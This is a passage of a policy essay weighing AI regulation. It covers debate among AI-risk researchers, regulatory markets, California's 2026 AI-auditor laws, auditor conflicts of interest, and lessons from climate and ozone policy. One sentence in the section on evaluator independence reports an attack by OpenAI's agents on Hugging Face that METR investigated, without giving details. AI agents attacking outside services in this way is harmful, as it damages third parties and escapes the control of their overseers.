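Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told Tabarrok that his post did not engage with what supporters of regulation believe. He said they know that regulation often fails and that companies often capture it. They want to try anyway because they think leaving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, unregulated is even more likely to end in disaster. Kokotajlo does not want more AI regulation in general. He would campaign only for particular rules he thinks would work if officials carried them out well, and he worries a good deal about whether they would.

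When another commenter asked which rules he meant, he gave a minimal proposal with two requirements. Companies would have to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret AGI project. They would also have to publish a document that lists the capabilities, goals and constraints their AI systems are supposed to have and explains why they believe the systems have them. If a company's only argument was that it had trained the system to behave well and had seen no sign of deception, outsiders would at least know that it had no stronger argument.

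His most far-reaching proposal would move all AGI research into a single United Nations project. A diverse group of countries could observe its work, send their own experts to argue about safety, and vote on each major training run.

State laws make large developers publish safety frameworks, which cover part of the minimal proposal. But New York's regular summaries of the risks from internal models go to the state, so the public will not learn from them what an unreleased system can do. Kokotajlo wanted public disclosure, which has the advantage that a captured or badly staffed agency cannot ignore public information.

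He would also welcome a pause in AGI development, though he thought the companies were too powerful for it to happen. He thought some other proposals were better and easier to pass, but a pause appealed to him partly because it is simpler and so harder for companies to distort in their favour. He feared that rules based on testing models and reducing the risks found could end up exempting the largest companies, and said his disillusionment about this was part of why he left OpenAI.

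### Ngo's objection and the replies

Richard Ngo rejected the form of Kokotajlo's argument because he distrusts any claim that a bad measure is worth trying when the world is doomed without it. Borrowing a remark by the researcher Scott Garrabrant, he argued that people who believe everything is doomed should be careful not to wreck things in case they are wrong. If they are right, humanity probably loses whatever they do. Their choices therefore matter most if the danger is smaller than they think, and in that case a drastic measure could itself cause the disaster.

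He feared that the regulation wanted by people who put the chance of catastrophe above 80 per cent could itself cause one, through tyranny or less competent safety work. He concluded that people who put the chance at 10 per cent should no longer consider the first group natural allies.

Kokotajlo replied that he had said regulation often goes badly, not that it is terrible. He compared it to surgery, which also goes badly at times but is still performed on patients who would otherwise probably die. He asked Ngo to name a regulation that very worried people were seriously proposing and that carried a significant risk of tyranny or incompetent safety work. Ngo did not name one in the thread, but he complained that he had seen little careful writing on how regulatory capture could increase extinction risk. The essay *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* attempts this through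 short stories, some of them deliberately incompatible with one another.

A commenter called Orpheus16 pointed out that many proposals fall between almost no regulation and a full pause, including licensing, reporting requirements, emergency preparedness and compulsory technical standards. How much Ngo's objection matters depends on which of these a government adopts. A duty to publish what a model can do gives officials no control over the model and could hardly produce a tyranny. The objection applies more strongly to Kokotajlo's United Nations project, because whoever gained control of it would have no rival. He proposes that many countries watch and vote as a safeguard, but a few powerful members might still dominate the project.

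Others doubted that leaving companies alone would prevent tyranny. Wei Dai, who said he had arguably lived under totalitarianism, thought AGI made it more likely and supported a pause partly to give people time to work out how to avoid it. Kokotajlo agreed that some kinds of regulation would reduce the risk.

Matthew Barnett argued that delaying AI could also delay medical advances and so let people die who would otherwise have lived. Before the pandemic, about 0.7 per cent of the world's population died each year. He reasoned that, for someone who cares mainly about people alive now, a one-year pause would therefore have to cut the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. Barnett put that chance at not much more than 10 per cent, so a pause would have to remove about a fifteenth of the risk. He found this plausible but was sceptical of the reasons people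 had given for expecting it. Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year pause just before AGI would improve the odds by more than ten percentage points.

Barnett's figure is probably too high, because it is right only if AGI arriving a year earlier would have saved everyone who died that year. A lower figure would make a pause easier to justify. But the two men's disagreement depends mostly on how much a pause would reduce the risk, and neither had evidence about that.

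### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed a way to use both public authority and private expertise. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) they describe a system with three parties: governments, private regulators, and the companies that build or deploy AI, which they call targets. It would work as follows:

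1. The government decides what outcomes regulation must achieve. For self-driving cars, for example, it might set a maximum rate of accidents.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which can be businesses or non-profit organisations.
3. Each AI company must buy the services of one of them, and then has to follow that regulator's rules.
4. The government checks whether the private regulators are achieving the outcomes, and can take away the licence of one that isn't.

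The private regulators compete on matters such as cost, convenience and better methods of supervision. They are not supposed to compete on how well they achieve the public goals, because the government sets those for all of them. If the system works, an AI company can choose a regulator that makes safety cheaper to achieve, but it must meet the same safety standard whichever one it chooses.

The proposal addresses several of the complaints that Tabarrok, Leung and Koonin make about governments. Officials would not have to write detailed technical rules that soon go out of date. A private regulator could pay enough to hire people who understand frontier models, and could use AI to supervise AI. It could also work in many countries, with a licence from each. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later version of the proposal, adds that private regulators need not coordinate globally, but concedes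 that the approach will not work in all circumstances.

Frontier AI may be one of the harder cases for private regulators, because the government has to be able to measure the outcomes they achieve. Cars crash often enough for officials to compare one private regulator's clients with another's within a year or two. AI catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose a government allows a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, and a lax private regulator lets the risk among its clients rise to 1 in 100. There would still be about a 90 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰) of no catastrophe in ten years, so the government would probably renew the regulator's licence even though it had allowed ten times the permitted risk. The government would have to judge private regulators by the quality of their tests instead, which requires some of the expertise that private regulation was meant to make unnecessary.

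*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names Hadfield and Clark's work as one of its main inspirations and relies even more on private bodies, which would do most of the regulatory work, including developing the technical standards. The framework treats competition between these bodies as a way to discover how to govern with the help of advanced AI.

### What California adopted

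On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws on private checking of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 had changed a great deal since it was introduced. According to a BillTrack50 summary, the original bill would have had the attorney general designate private bodies for three-year terms to set safety standards, audit developers and certify models. Developers would have received legal advantages in return. A later draft, which the California State Assembly analysed in committee, would have used a state commission on AI standards and safety.

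The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is more modest. By 1 January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how private auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". Applicants must show technical expertise and describe their proposed tests and methods. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for example because of a conflict of interest, a false statement or poor cybersecurity. Each organisation reports to the agency and the Legislature every year on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding.

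AB 1405 covers a larger group. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may check whether an AI company's internal controls comply with California law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company in which it has an interest that could impair its judgment. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version drops that ban but keeps a 12-month limit on moves from company to auditor. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, an auditing firm may not assign someone who was recently responsible for the same matter at the company.

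California took from Hadfield and Clark the idea that the state approves private checkers and can withdraw its approval, but it left out the other two parts of their proposal. The state sets no outcome for the checkers to achieve, and SB 813 explicitly makes hiring one voluntary, whereas Illinois's law requires audits. A California developer's main legal incentive to get an audit is that a court may consider it when someone sues over harm from an AI system, though the audit does not decide the case.

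Developers had little to fear from these laws. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported both laws and on the same day asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it thought separate Californian standards would add to a patchwork of rules while national and international standards were still being developed.

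On 18 September, Newsom signed an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year and convened four outside experts, including Hadfield, to advise on stronger laws. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting report in November. The report proposes a system much closer to regulatory markets, in which the state would set baseline standards and companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that licensed verifiers would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings.

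The report goes beyond Hadfield and Clark's model in that it would give the state direct powers. Officials could order an immediate shutdown of a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and the developer could then challenge the order in court. They could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The proposals have no legal force unless the Legislature passes them. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised quick action on incident reporting and shutdown powers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

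### Checkers who depend on the companies they check

SB 813 lets a developer pay its own verifier at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Critics of such arrangements argue that a verifier that wants to be hired again will go easy on the customer. Credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis are the best-known example.

Banks that turned mortgages into securities paid the agencies to rate them. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and then hire the one that offered the best rating. Regulators had also written ratings into their rules, which meant that many investors needed highly rated securities whether or not the ratings were accurate. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

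Competition may have made ratings worse. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies' corporate bond ratings rose and became less useful for predicting which companies would default. This is a serious problem for regulatory markets, which rely on competition. Hadfield and Clark would answer that the government in their proposal enforces a minimum standard, which American regulators did not do. A 2006 law let the Securities and Exchange Commission supervise the agencies but barred it from regulating the substance of their ratings. The answer works only if officials notice when standards fall, and they may not when the harm to be prevented is a rare catastrophe.

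The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, goes further than letting a manufacturer pay an outside checker by authorising some of the manufacturer's own employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. Boeing's employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX, an airliner with new software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the software to assess it independently. In a 2016 Boeing survey, which a House of Representatives committee published in 2020, 39 per cent of respondents doing this work reported possible undue pressure.

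Boeing is weaker evidence against regulatory markets than the rating agencies are, because a private regulator would be a separate organisation and its staff would not answer to the developer's managers. Also, no passenger on an American airline died in an accident between February 2009 and April 2018, while the FAA was delegating work to manufacturers. It is more worrying that the FAA kept the power to examine Boeing's software itself but didn't understand the software well enough to see that it should.

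AI evaluators already describe some of the same pressure. A staff member at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them, CalMatters reported. When METR investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models and relied on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Neither fact shows that METR softened its findings. But an evaluator that depends on a company for both access and money has two reasons not to offend it, and SB 813's rule on payment deals with only part of the financial one.

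Newsom's panel asked the state to consider assigning evaluators to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat which suggests that this can work. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors commonly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers and the state regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

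The regulator in Gujarat could send someone to measure the same chimney again. California would have to recheck judgments about whether a model is dangerous, which there is no agreed way to measure, and it would have few qualified evaluators to choose from. It could still pay evaluators from a common fund and guarantee their access to the models by law, so that they would not lose income or access for reporting unfavorable findings.

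## What the record on climate change shows about governments

Tabarrok cites climate change as a danger that officials neglect, and Koonin cites it as a case where countries promised more than they delivered. Either argument counts against AI regulation only if governments failed on climate change for reasons that also apply to AI. Governments have fallen far short of their own climate targets. But some of their policies have cut emissions, and they largely solved a similar problem, the damage to the ozone layer.

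### The shortfall

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, almost every country agreed to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each country sets its own pledge, and the agreement has no penalty for missing it. Every year the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the goals with countries' pledges and with the policies they have adopted.

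UNEP's Emissions Gap Report for 2026, published in October, concludes that the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5°C of warming. According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), warming could reach 2.8°C by 2100 if current policies continue. It would be 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets. To keep the overshoot as small as possible, the world would have to cut emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035, but the pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 per cent.

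A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected less warming, 2.3 to 2.5°C, if countries kept their pledges. The projection has since risen because the United States formally left the Paris Agreement and researchers revised their estimates of past emissions upwards, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). Part of the increase therefore follows from one American election. The new administration also ordered coal plants to stay open longer than planned, weakened fuel-efficiency standards for cars and ended tax credits for wind and solar projects, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026).

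Governments also still subsidise fossil fuels, though the amount depends on what counts as a subsidy. In a 2023 paper, the International Monetary Fund estimated that explicit subsidies, which let users pay less for a fuel than it costs to supply, were about $1.3 trillion in 2022. Its better-known total of $7 trillion, about 7 per cent of the world economy, adds implicit subsidies. These are mostly the uncharged taxes that would make users pay for the harm from using fuel, including warming, local air pollution and traffic congestion.

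The $1.3 trillion is the clearer sign of bad climate policy, because it measures active support for fossil fuels, while the larger figure mainly measures an externality that governments have left untaxed. But 2022 was an unusual year, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices and governments were protecting consumers from them.

### Cuts that governments achieved

The outlook was worse before the Paris Agreement. Climate Action Tracker, a research project that assesses national policies, estimated in 2015 that existing policies would lead to about 3.6°C of warming by 2100. By 2025 its estimate had fallen to about 2.6°C. Similarly, the policies in place in 2015 implied that emissions would rise by 16 per cent by 2030, but by 2023 UNEP expected a rise of only 3 per cent.

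UNEP's projection of warming under current policies fell from 3.1°C in its 2024 report to 2.8°C in its 2025 report, but PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, attributes 0.1°C of that drop to changes in method (*UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025*, 2025).

Cheaper technology explains much of the rest. Scripps News reports that since the Paris Agreement, countries have added renewable capacity at three times the expected pace, and solar power at seven times. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as in 2023, according to *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay published that year in Second Thoughts by the software engineer Steve Newman. Governments also deserve some credit for the falling price. Subsidies in Germany and later in China gave manufacturers a market while panels were still expensive, and they learned to make panels more cheaply as they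 made more.

Such subsidies can also build political support for themselves. *Institutions and Climate Change* (Campos, Ginefra and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on climate policy, reports that German renewable subsidies created 338,500 jobs, more than the country had in coal. When the federal government tried to cut the payments in 2012, states with many of these jobs blocked the cuts in the upper house.

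The broadest search for policies that worked is *Climate Policies That Achieved Major Emission Reductions* (2024), which Annika Stechemesser and colleagues published in the journal Science. They examined about 1,500 policies that 41 countries had adopted between 1998 and 2022. Most evaluations start with a policy and look for its effect, but the researchers worked in the opposite direction:

1. For each country they looked separately at electricity, industry, buildings and transport. A statistical model estimated what emissions in each sector should have been, given conditions such as economic growth and the trend in other countries.
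2. An algorithm searched for dates at which emissions dropped well below that estimate and stayed there.
3. The researchers then checked which policies the country had introduced or tightened around each date.

"Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions", a 2024 paper in Science, links 63 large drops in emissions to policies, with a total reduction of between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Most of the successful cases combined several measures. Bans on coal plants or petrol cars produced large drops only when combined with taxes or other price incentives, as in Britain's coal phase-out and Norway's switch to electric cars. Taxes, unusually, sometimes worked alone.

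Several policies often contributed to one drop, and the method misses policies whose effects are small or build up slowly, so the results don't mean that 63 policies succeeded and more than 1,400 failed. Still, large cuts were rare. Even the upper estimate of 1.8 billion tonnes is only about 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2025. Climate laws in general have had modest effects too. Campos and colleagues cite an estimate that legislation reduces emissions by 0.78 per cent in the short run and 1.79 per cent in the long run, whereas reaching net zero requires cuts of about 7 per cent a year.

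### Britain's Climate Change Act

The United Kingdom's Climate Change Act of 2008 is the best-known attempt to make a government keep a long-term climate promise. It requires ministers to set a legal limit on emissions for each five-year period, about twelve years in advance. An independent Climate Change Committee recommends the limits and reports to Parliament on whether the government is on course to meet them.

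The Act came out of ordinary party competition. David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, was using climate change to move his party towards the centre, and Labour ministers did not want theirs to be the only major party opposing a climate bill. The approaching election gave politicians a reason to act, whereas Tabarrok expects elections to make them neglect such problems.

By 2024 the UK's territorial emissions were about 54 per cent below their 1990 level, and most of that fall had come since the Climate Change Act 2008. Coal generated about 40 per cent of the country's electricity in 2012, and the last coal power station closed in September 2024. Measures other than the Act caused much of the decline in coal, including a minimum carbon price for power stations and European limits on air pollution. The emissions figures exclude emissions from making the goods that Britain imports.

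Parliament passed the Act almost unanimously, but the agreement behind it has broken down. Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised in October 2025 to repeal it, and Reform UK, which was then leading the national polls, also wants to abandon the country's net-zero target. The Act's future may therefore depend on the next general election, which is not due until 2029.

Australia had a similar body for a much shorter time before the country's climate policy collapsed. In 2011 a Labor government agreed to create an independent authority to recommend how far to cut emissions. Labor lost the 2013 election to Tony Abbott, who was already dismantling that policy by the time the authority recommended a target. An independent body can embarrass a government that abandons a target, but it cannot stop one that is willing to be embarrassed.

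### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, so its loss would cause more skin cancer. The problem was much like climate change because the gases stayed in the air for decades, the harm came slowly, and emissions from any country affected all the others.

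Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later tightened the limits several times. Every country has ratified it, and the world has phased out about 99 per cent of the substances it controls. In a 2022 assessment for the United Nations, scientists projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica and by about 2040 over most of the world.

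CFCs were easier for governments to regulate than greenhouse gases. A few chemical companies made most of the world's supply, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Greenhouse gases come from power stations, cars, steelworks and farms in every country. CFC producers could also stay in business after a ban by developing and selling the replacements, whereas an oil company that stopped selling oil would lose most of its revenue.

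The cost of replacing CFCs was low as well. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared official American estimates from the time of the Montreal Protocol with later estimates for the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997:

| | Cost to the United States | Benefit to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | $21 billion | about $3.6 trillion |
| CFC cuts by the United States alone | $21 billion | about $1.4 trillion |
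| Kyoto Protocol | $325 billion | $12 billion |

The exact figures are uncertain, since they depend on how economists value preventing a death and how they discount benefits in the distant future. But the difference is too large for these choices to explain all of it. An American official who ignored foreigners completely, as Tabarrok expects officials to do, would still have wanted to ban CFCs but would have rejected Kyoto, which cost a lot and set no limits on developing countries' emissions.

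Regulation, or the expectation of it, helped to produce the substitutes that then made regulation cheap, so their availability is not a fully independent explanation. DuPont had largely stopped looking for replacements in the early 1980s, when new American rules seemed unlikely, and resumed the search when regulation became likely again. In 1986 it said that it could produce substitutes within about five years if there was a market for them. The solar subsidies also helped to produce technology that made regulation cheaper, though this took much longer.

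Governments could also check whether countries were obeying the treaty. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, which meant somebody was making it illegally. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery. Other countries could find the violation without inspecting factories because the gas had mixed into air they could sample.

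### Democracies and autocracies

If elections were the main reason for the failure on climate change, countries without competitive elections should have done better. Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer tested this in *National Institutions and Global Public Goods* (2009) with data on 185 countries from 1990 to 2004. They measured political commitments, such as ratifying climate treaties, separately from emissions. Democracies made stronger commitments, but democracy's effect on emissions was ambiguous.

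Marina Povitkina found a possible reason in *The Limits of Democracy in Tackling Climate Change* (2018). In her data, more democratic countries had lower emissions than less democratic ones only where corruption was low. Both studies compare countries that differ in many other ways, so neither can establish what would happen if a given country became more democratic.

Good government does not guarantee low emissions. Campos and colleagues describe a study in which better governance went with lower emissions in emerging economies but higher emissions in advanced ones. They suggest that standard measures of governance capture how well a state carries out its policies, but not which policies it chooses. If so, a state could score well whether it expands coal mining or closes its mines.

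China is the usual example of an authoritarian government that can plan further ahead than democracies. It installs more solar power than any other country, but it also builds the most coal plants. Preliminary figures for 2025 reported by NDTV show emissions rising in China, Indonesia and the United States and falling in India, Russia and the European Union. One year's figures prove little, but both groups include democracies and an authoritarian state.

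Differences among democracies, such as the differences in electoral rules that Jared Finnegan and others have studied, may be more informative than the comparison with autocracies. For AI, that comparison also matters less than the weak link between climate commitments and emissions. Democracies are good at signing climate treaties but don't reliably cut emissions to match, so the number of AI laws they pass is poor evidence of how much they will reduce the risk.

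### What the oil companies knew

Oil companies contributed to governments' failure on climate change. They had studied global warming for decades, but told the public that the science was more doubtful than their own researchers believed.

According to Bommasani and colleagues, a 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobby group, linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. An engineer, John Laurmann, later told one of the Institute's task forces that warming could halt the world's economic growth. Six months after that, in 1980, the Institute published a booklet that promoted the growth of fossil fuels and played down the danger.

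In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared temperature projections that Exxon and ExxonMobil scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. The projections came from internal documents and scientific papers, and between 63 and 83 per cent of them were accurate, depending on how the comparison was done. On average the scientists predicted warming of about 0.2°C per decade, and their forecasts were at least as good as those of independent researchers.

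Bommasani and colleagues describe these results as projections with "63%-83% accuracy", which is slightly wrong because the percentage is the share of projections that matched later temperatures, not the accuracy of each one.

ExxonMobil's public statements on climate change were very different from its internal documents. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications* (2017), Supran and Oreskes found that about 80 per cent of the internal documents that took a position acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by humans. Only 12 per cent of the company's paid newspaper editorials did, and 81 per cent expressed doubt. ExxonMobil denies that it misled the public and accuses the researchers of selecting documents unfairly.

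It is hard to say how much Exxon's secrecy delayed government action, because officials did not depend on the company for their information. President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers had described the danger in 1965, and by 1992 governments knew enough to sign a climate treaty. The industry's public campaign probably did more damage than its secrecy, because it gave politicians who did not want to act a respectable reason to wait.

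Opposition also came from workers and regions with honest reasons to defend coal, not only from companies that misled people. Campos and colleagues recount how German unions helped win €40 billion in support and a coal phase-out that can last until 2038. Industry influence therefore explains part of the failure even where nobody lied.

The oil industry's record also weakens the case for leaving the decision to companies. Tabarrok thinks firms look further ahead than governments, and Exxon did make accurate forecasts decades ahead. But it had little reason to act on them, because most of the damage would fall on people who did not own its shares. Bommasani and colleagues argue that independent checks on the oil industry's knowledge would have helped governments act sooner, and that AI companies now know more about their models than anyone else does. They do not accuse AI companies of having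 the same motives as oil companies.

### Climate, ozone and frontier AI

Climate change is only one possible precedent for AI, and in some respects ozone is the closer one.

| | Climate change | Ozone depletion | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Billions of users and many producers in every region | A small number of chemical companies | A few companies, though others follow as methods spread |
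| Cost of restraint | Trillions of dollars in new infrastructure | Low, once substitutes existed | Low for tests and audits, possibly very high for a pause |
| Visibility of harm | Gradual, but increasingly visible in heat and floods | Invisible until scientists found a hole over Antarctica in 1985 | Isolated incidents, with no catastrophe so far |
| Time available | Decades | Decades | Unknown, possibly a few years |
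| Ease of measurement | Good for temperature and fairly good for emissions | Very good, even for illegal production | Poor, with no agreed measure of danger |
| Strength of incumbents | Very strong, with support from workers and regions | Moderate, because they could sell the substitutes | Strong, with no safer product that would clearly earn more |

Regulating advanced AI avoids one of the main obstacles that climate policy faces. A government has to supervise a few frontier developers, rather than change how hundreds of millions of people heat their homes or travel to work. This will remain true at least until cheaper training methods let many more developers reach dangerous capabilities.

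In Second Thoughts, Newman argues that AI safety measures would cost a trivial amount compared with rebuilding the world's energy system. That is plausible for safety plans, incident reports and outside tests, but much less so for a long pause in development, which could delay the medical and economic benefits that Koonin describes. The climate record therefore gives more reason to doubt that governments will limit AI capabilities than that they can require disclosure.

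Newman also points out a difference between climate policy and AI regulation that weakens Tabarrok's example of environmental reviews. Climate policy now depends on building wind farms, power lines and factories, so delays from permits and lawsuits hinder it. A clumsy rule that delays an AI release may still serve its purpose, because slowing AI down can make it safer, although people lose useful applications in the meantime.

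Safe AI compares badly as a substitute with solar power and the replacements for CFCs. Solar power spread because it became cheap, even in countries that did not care about the climate, and DuPont could make money from replacing CFCs. Newman doubts that safe AI will ever beat unsafe AI on economic merits alone. Customers may prefer reliable models, but a model can be reliable enough to sell and still help someone make a weapon. If he is right, AI rules will need enforcement for much longer than the CFC ban did.

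The largest disadvantage in regulating AI, compared with climate change, is that progress is harder to measure. Governments missed their climate targets even though anyone could see how far behind they were. With AI, they may not know whether they are behind. Other countries can't detect the training of a model by sampling the air, as they can with greenhouse gases, so officials depend on access to the company's records and systems.

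The law professor Simon Chesterman is more pessimistic in an article for Just Security, where he gives three reasons for the weakness of AI governance. First, power has moved from public bodies to companies. Universities released most machine learning models in 2014, but by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant ones. Second, states fear that strict rules would drive innovation elsewhere. Third, international institutions handle collective problems badly, with climate change as the prime example. As a result, he argues, those with the most power to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so.

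Chesterman proposes an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but he doubts that governments will create one in time. Negotiators founded the nuclear agency while people were still suffering the effects of the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and AI has produced no comparable disaster. The laws passed in Europe and the American states since his article show that some governments will act without such a disaster, but none of those laws solves the international problem.

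The response to ozone depletion is a partial counterexample to the idea that governments act only after a disaster. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and long before anyone could count the additional cancers. But the hole had alarmed the public, and 13 years had passed since Molina and Rowland's warning. Rich countries took until 1996 to end most CFC production. This response succeeded, but an equally slow response to AI would come too late if dangerous AI is only a few years away.

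Newman argues from the slowness of climate policy that people concerned about AI should build the means to regulate it before they agree on the rules. He wants skilled agencies, and organisations outside government that can draft good policies and earn politicians' trust. The climate movement spent decades building this capacity, and when Congress was ready to spend heavily in 2022, the movement's experts had well-designed provisions to offer for the Inflation Reduction Act.

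Research on climate institutions supports his argument about agencies. Campos and colleagues describe a study of 169 countries in which creating a dedicated climate ministry reduced emissions by about 1.06 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person over five years. The reductions came only in states that already had strong administrations. Ireland and Finland tried to copy Britain's Climate Change Act and got worse results because their institutions were different. In Britain, decades of privatisation and staff cuts have made the Act harder to carry out. Writing an AI law before building an agency that can apply it would risk the same problem.

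Newman's main example also shows a limit of skillful drafting that he could not have known about in 2023. In July 2025, a new majority in Congress voted to end the Inflation Reduction Act's tax credits for new wind and solar projects early, less than three years after Congress passed them.

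## Whether elections make governments short-sighted

Tabarrok's case against AI regulation depends on the claim that elected officials ignore harm that occurs after their terms end. Political scientists have tested a version of this claim on policies that protect people from floods, storms and epidemics. Voters judge a government by what they can see, such as a cheque that arrives after a flood. They don't notice when a levee holds, and they cannot know how much damage it prevented. An official who wants to win the next election may therefore gain more from paying for repairs than from preventing the damage. An effective AI safety rule would have the same disadvantage, because voters would not see the catastrophe it prevented.

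### American voters and disaster spending

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared two kinds of federal spending in US counties. Relief spending comes after a disaster and goes mostly to individuals, such as farmers who have lost their crops. Preparedness spending comes before a disaster and pays for things like flood control, firefighter training and earthquake planning. For each presidential election from 1988 to 2004, they totaled each kind of spending, and the damage from disasters, over the previous three years. They checked whether the president's party did better in counties where the government had spent more, after allowing for lasting differences between counties and for national conditions in each election year.

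Voters rewarded relief spending. If relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Nationally, that equals roughly $27,000 of relief for each extra vote. The estimated effect of preparedness spending on votes was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Federal budgets matched these incentives. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Relief spending grew from $5 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68 in the three years before the 2004 election. Preparedness spending fell from $1.41 to $0.53 per person, excluding a programme of firefighting grants that dealt mostly with terrorism.

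Healy and Malhotra estimated what this neglect cost as follows:

1. They compared the damage in each county with what the government had spent on preparedness there over the previous two election cycles. An increase of 1 per cent in preparedness went with a fall of 0.105 per cent in damage during the next four-year cycle.
2. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so a fall of 0.105 per cent saved about $49.4 million.
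3. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so an increase of 1 per cent cost $6.7 million. Dividing the saving by the cost gives $7.37 saved for each dollar spent, in one cycle alone.
4. A levee also prevents damage in later cycles, but it wears out, and a saving in the future is worth less than the same saving today. With interest at 4 per cent a year and wear at 6 per cent, each cycle's saving is worth the previous one's divided by about 1.47. Adding up all the future cycles gives about $15.

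The $15 is a rough figure. The standard error of the first-step estimate implies a saving of about $1.60 to $13 in a single cycle, though even the low end exceeds the dollar spent. Healy and Malhotra also point out that they measured an average. Governments probably pay for the most urgent projects first, so an extra dollar would save less than the average.

They then looked for the reason voters ignored preparedness, and ruled out several explanations. Short memories did not explain it, because voters rewarded spending in the last year before an election no more than earlier spending. Nor did uncertainty about which president deserved the credit, because voters did not reward even projects that began and ended within one term. Large projects won no more votes than small ones. Voters did respond to who received the money. Direct payments to individuals won votes, while relief for shared purposes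 such as clearing debris did not, and only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending went to individuals.

The voters in this study were not short-sighted in the usual sense, since they remembered spending from two or three years earlier. They rewarded governments that had given them money. This is discouraging for AI safety, because its benefits are shared by everybody rather than paid to particular people, and longer terms of office would not change that.

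Some kinds of prevention are popular. After the September 2001 attacks, the US government spent heavily on airport security, which passengers see whenever they fly. Experts had warned for some time about weak levees in California's Central Valley, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. The next year, 64 per cent of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, and the measure won majorities even in areas that would get little direct benefit.

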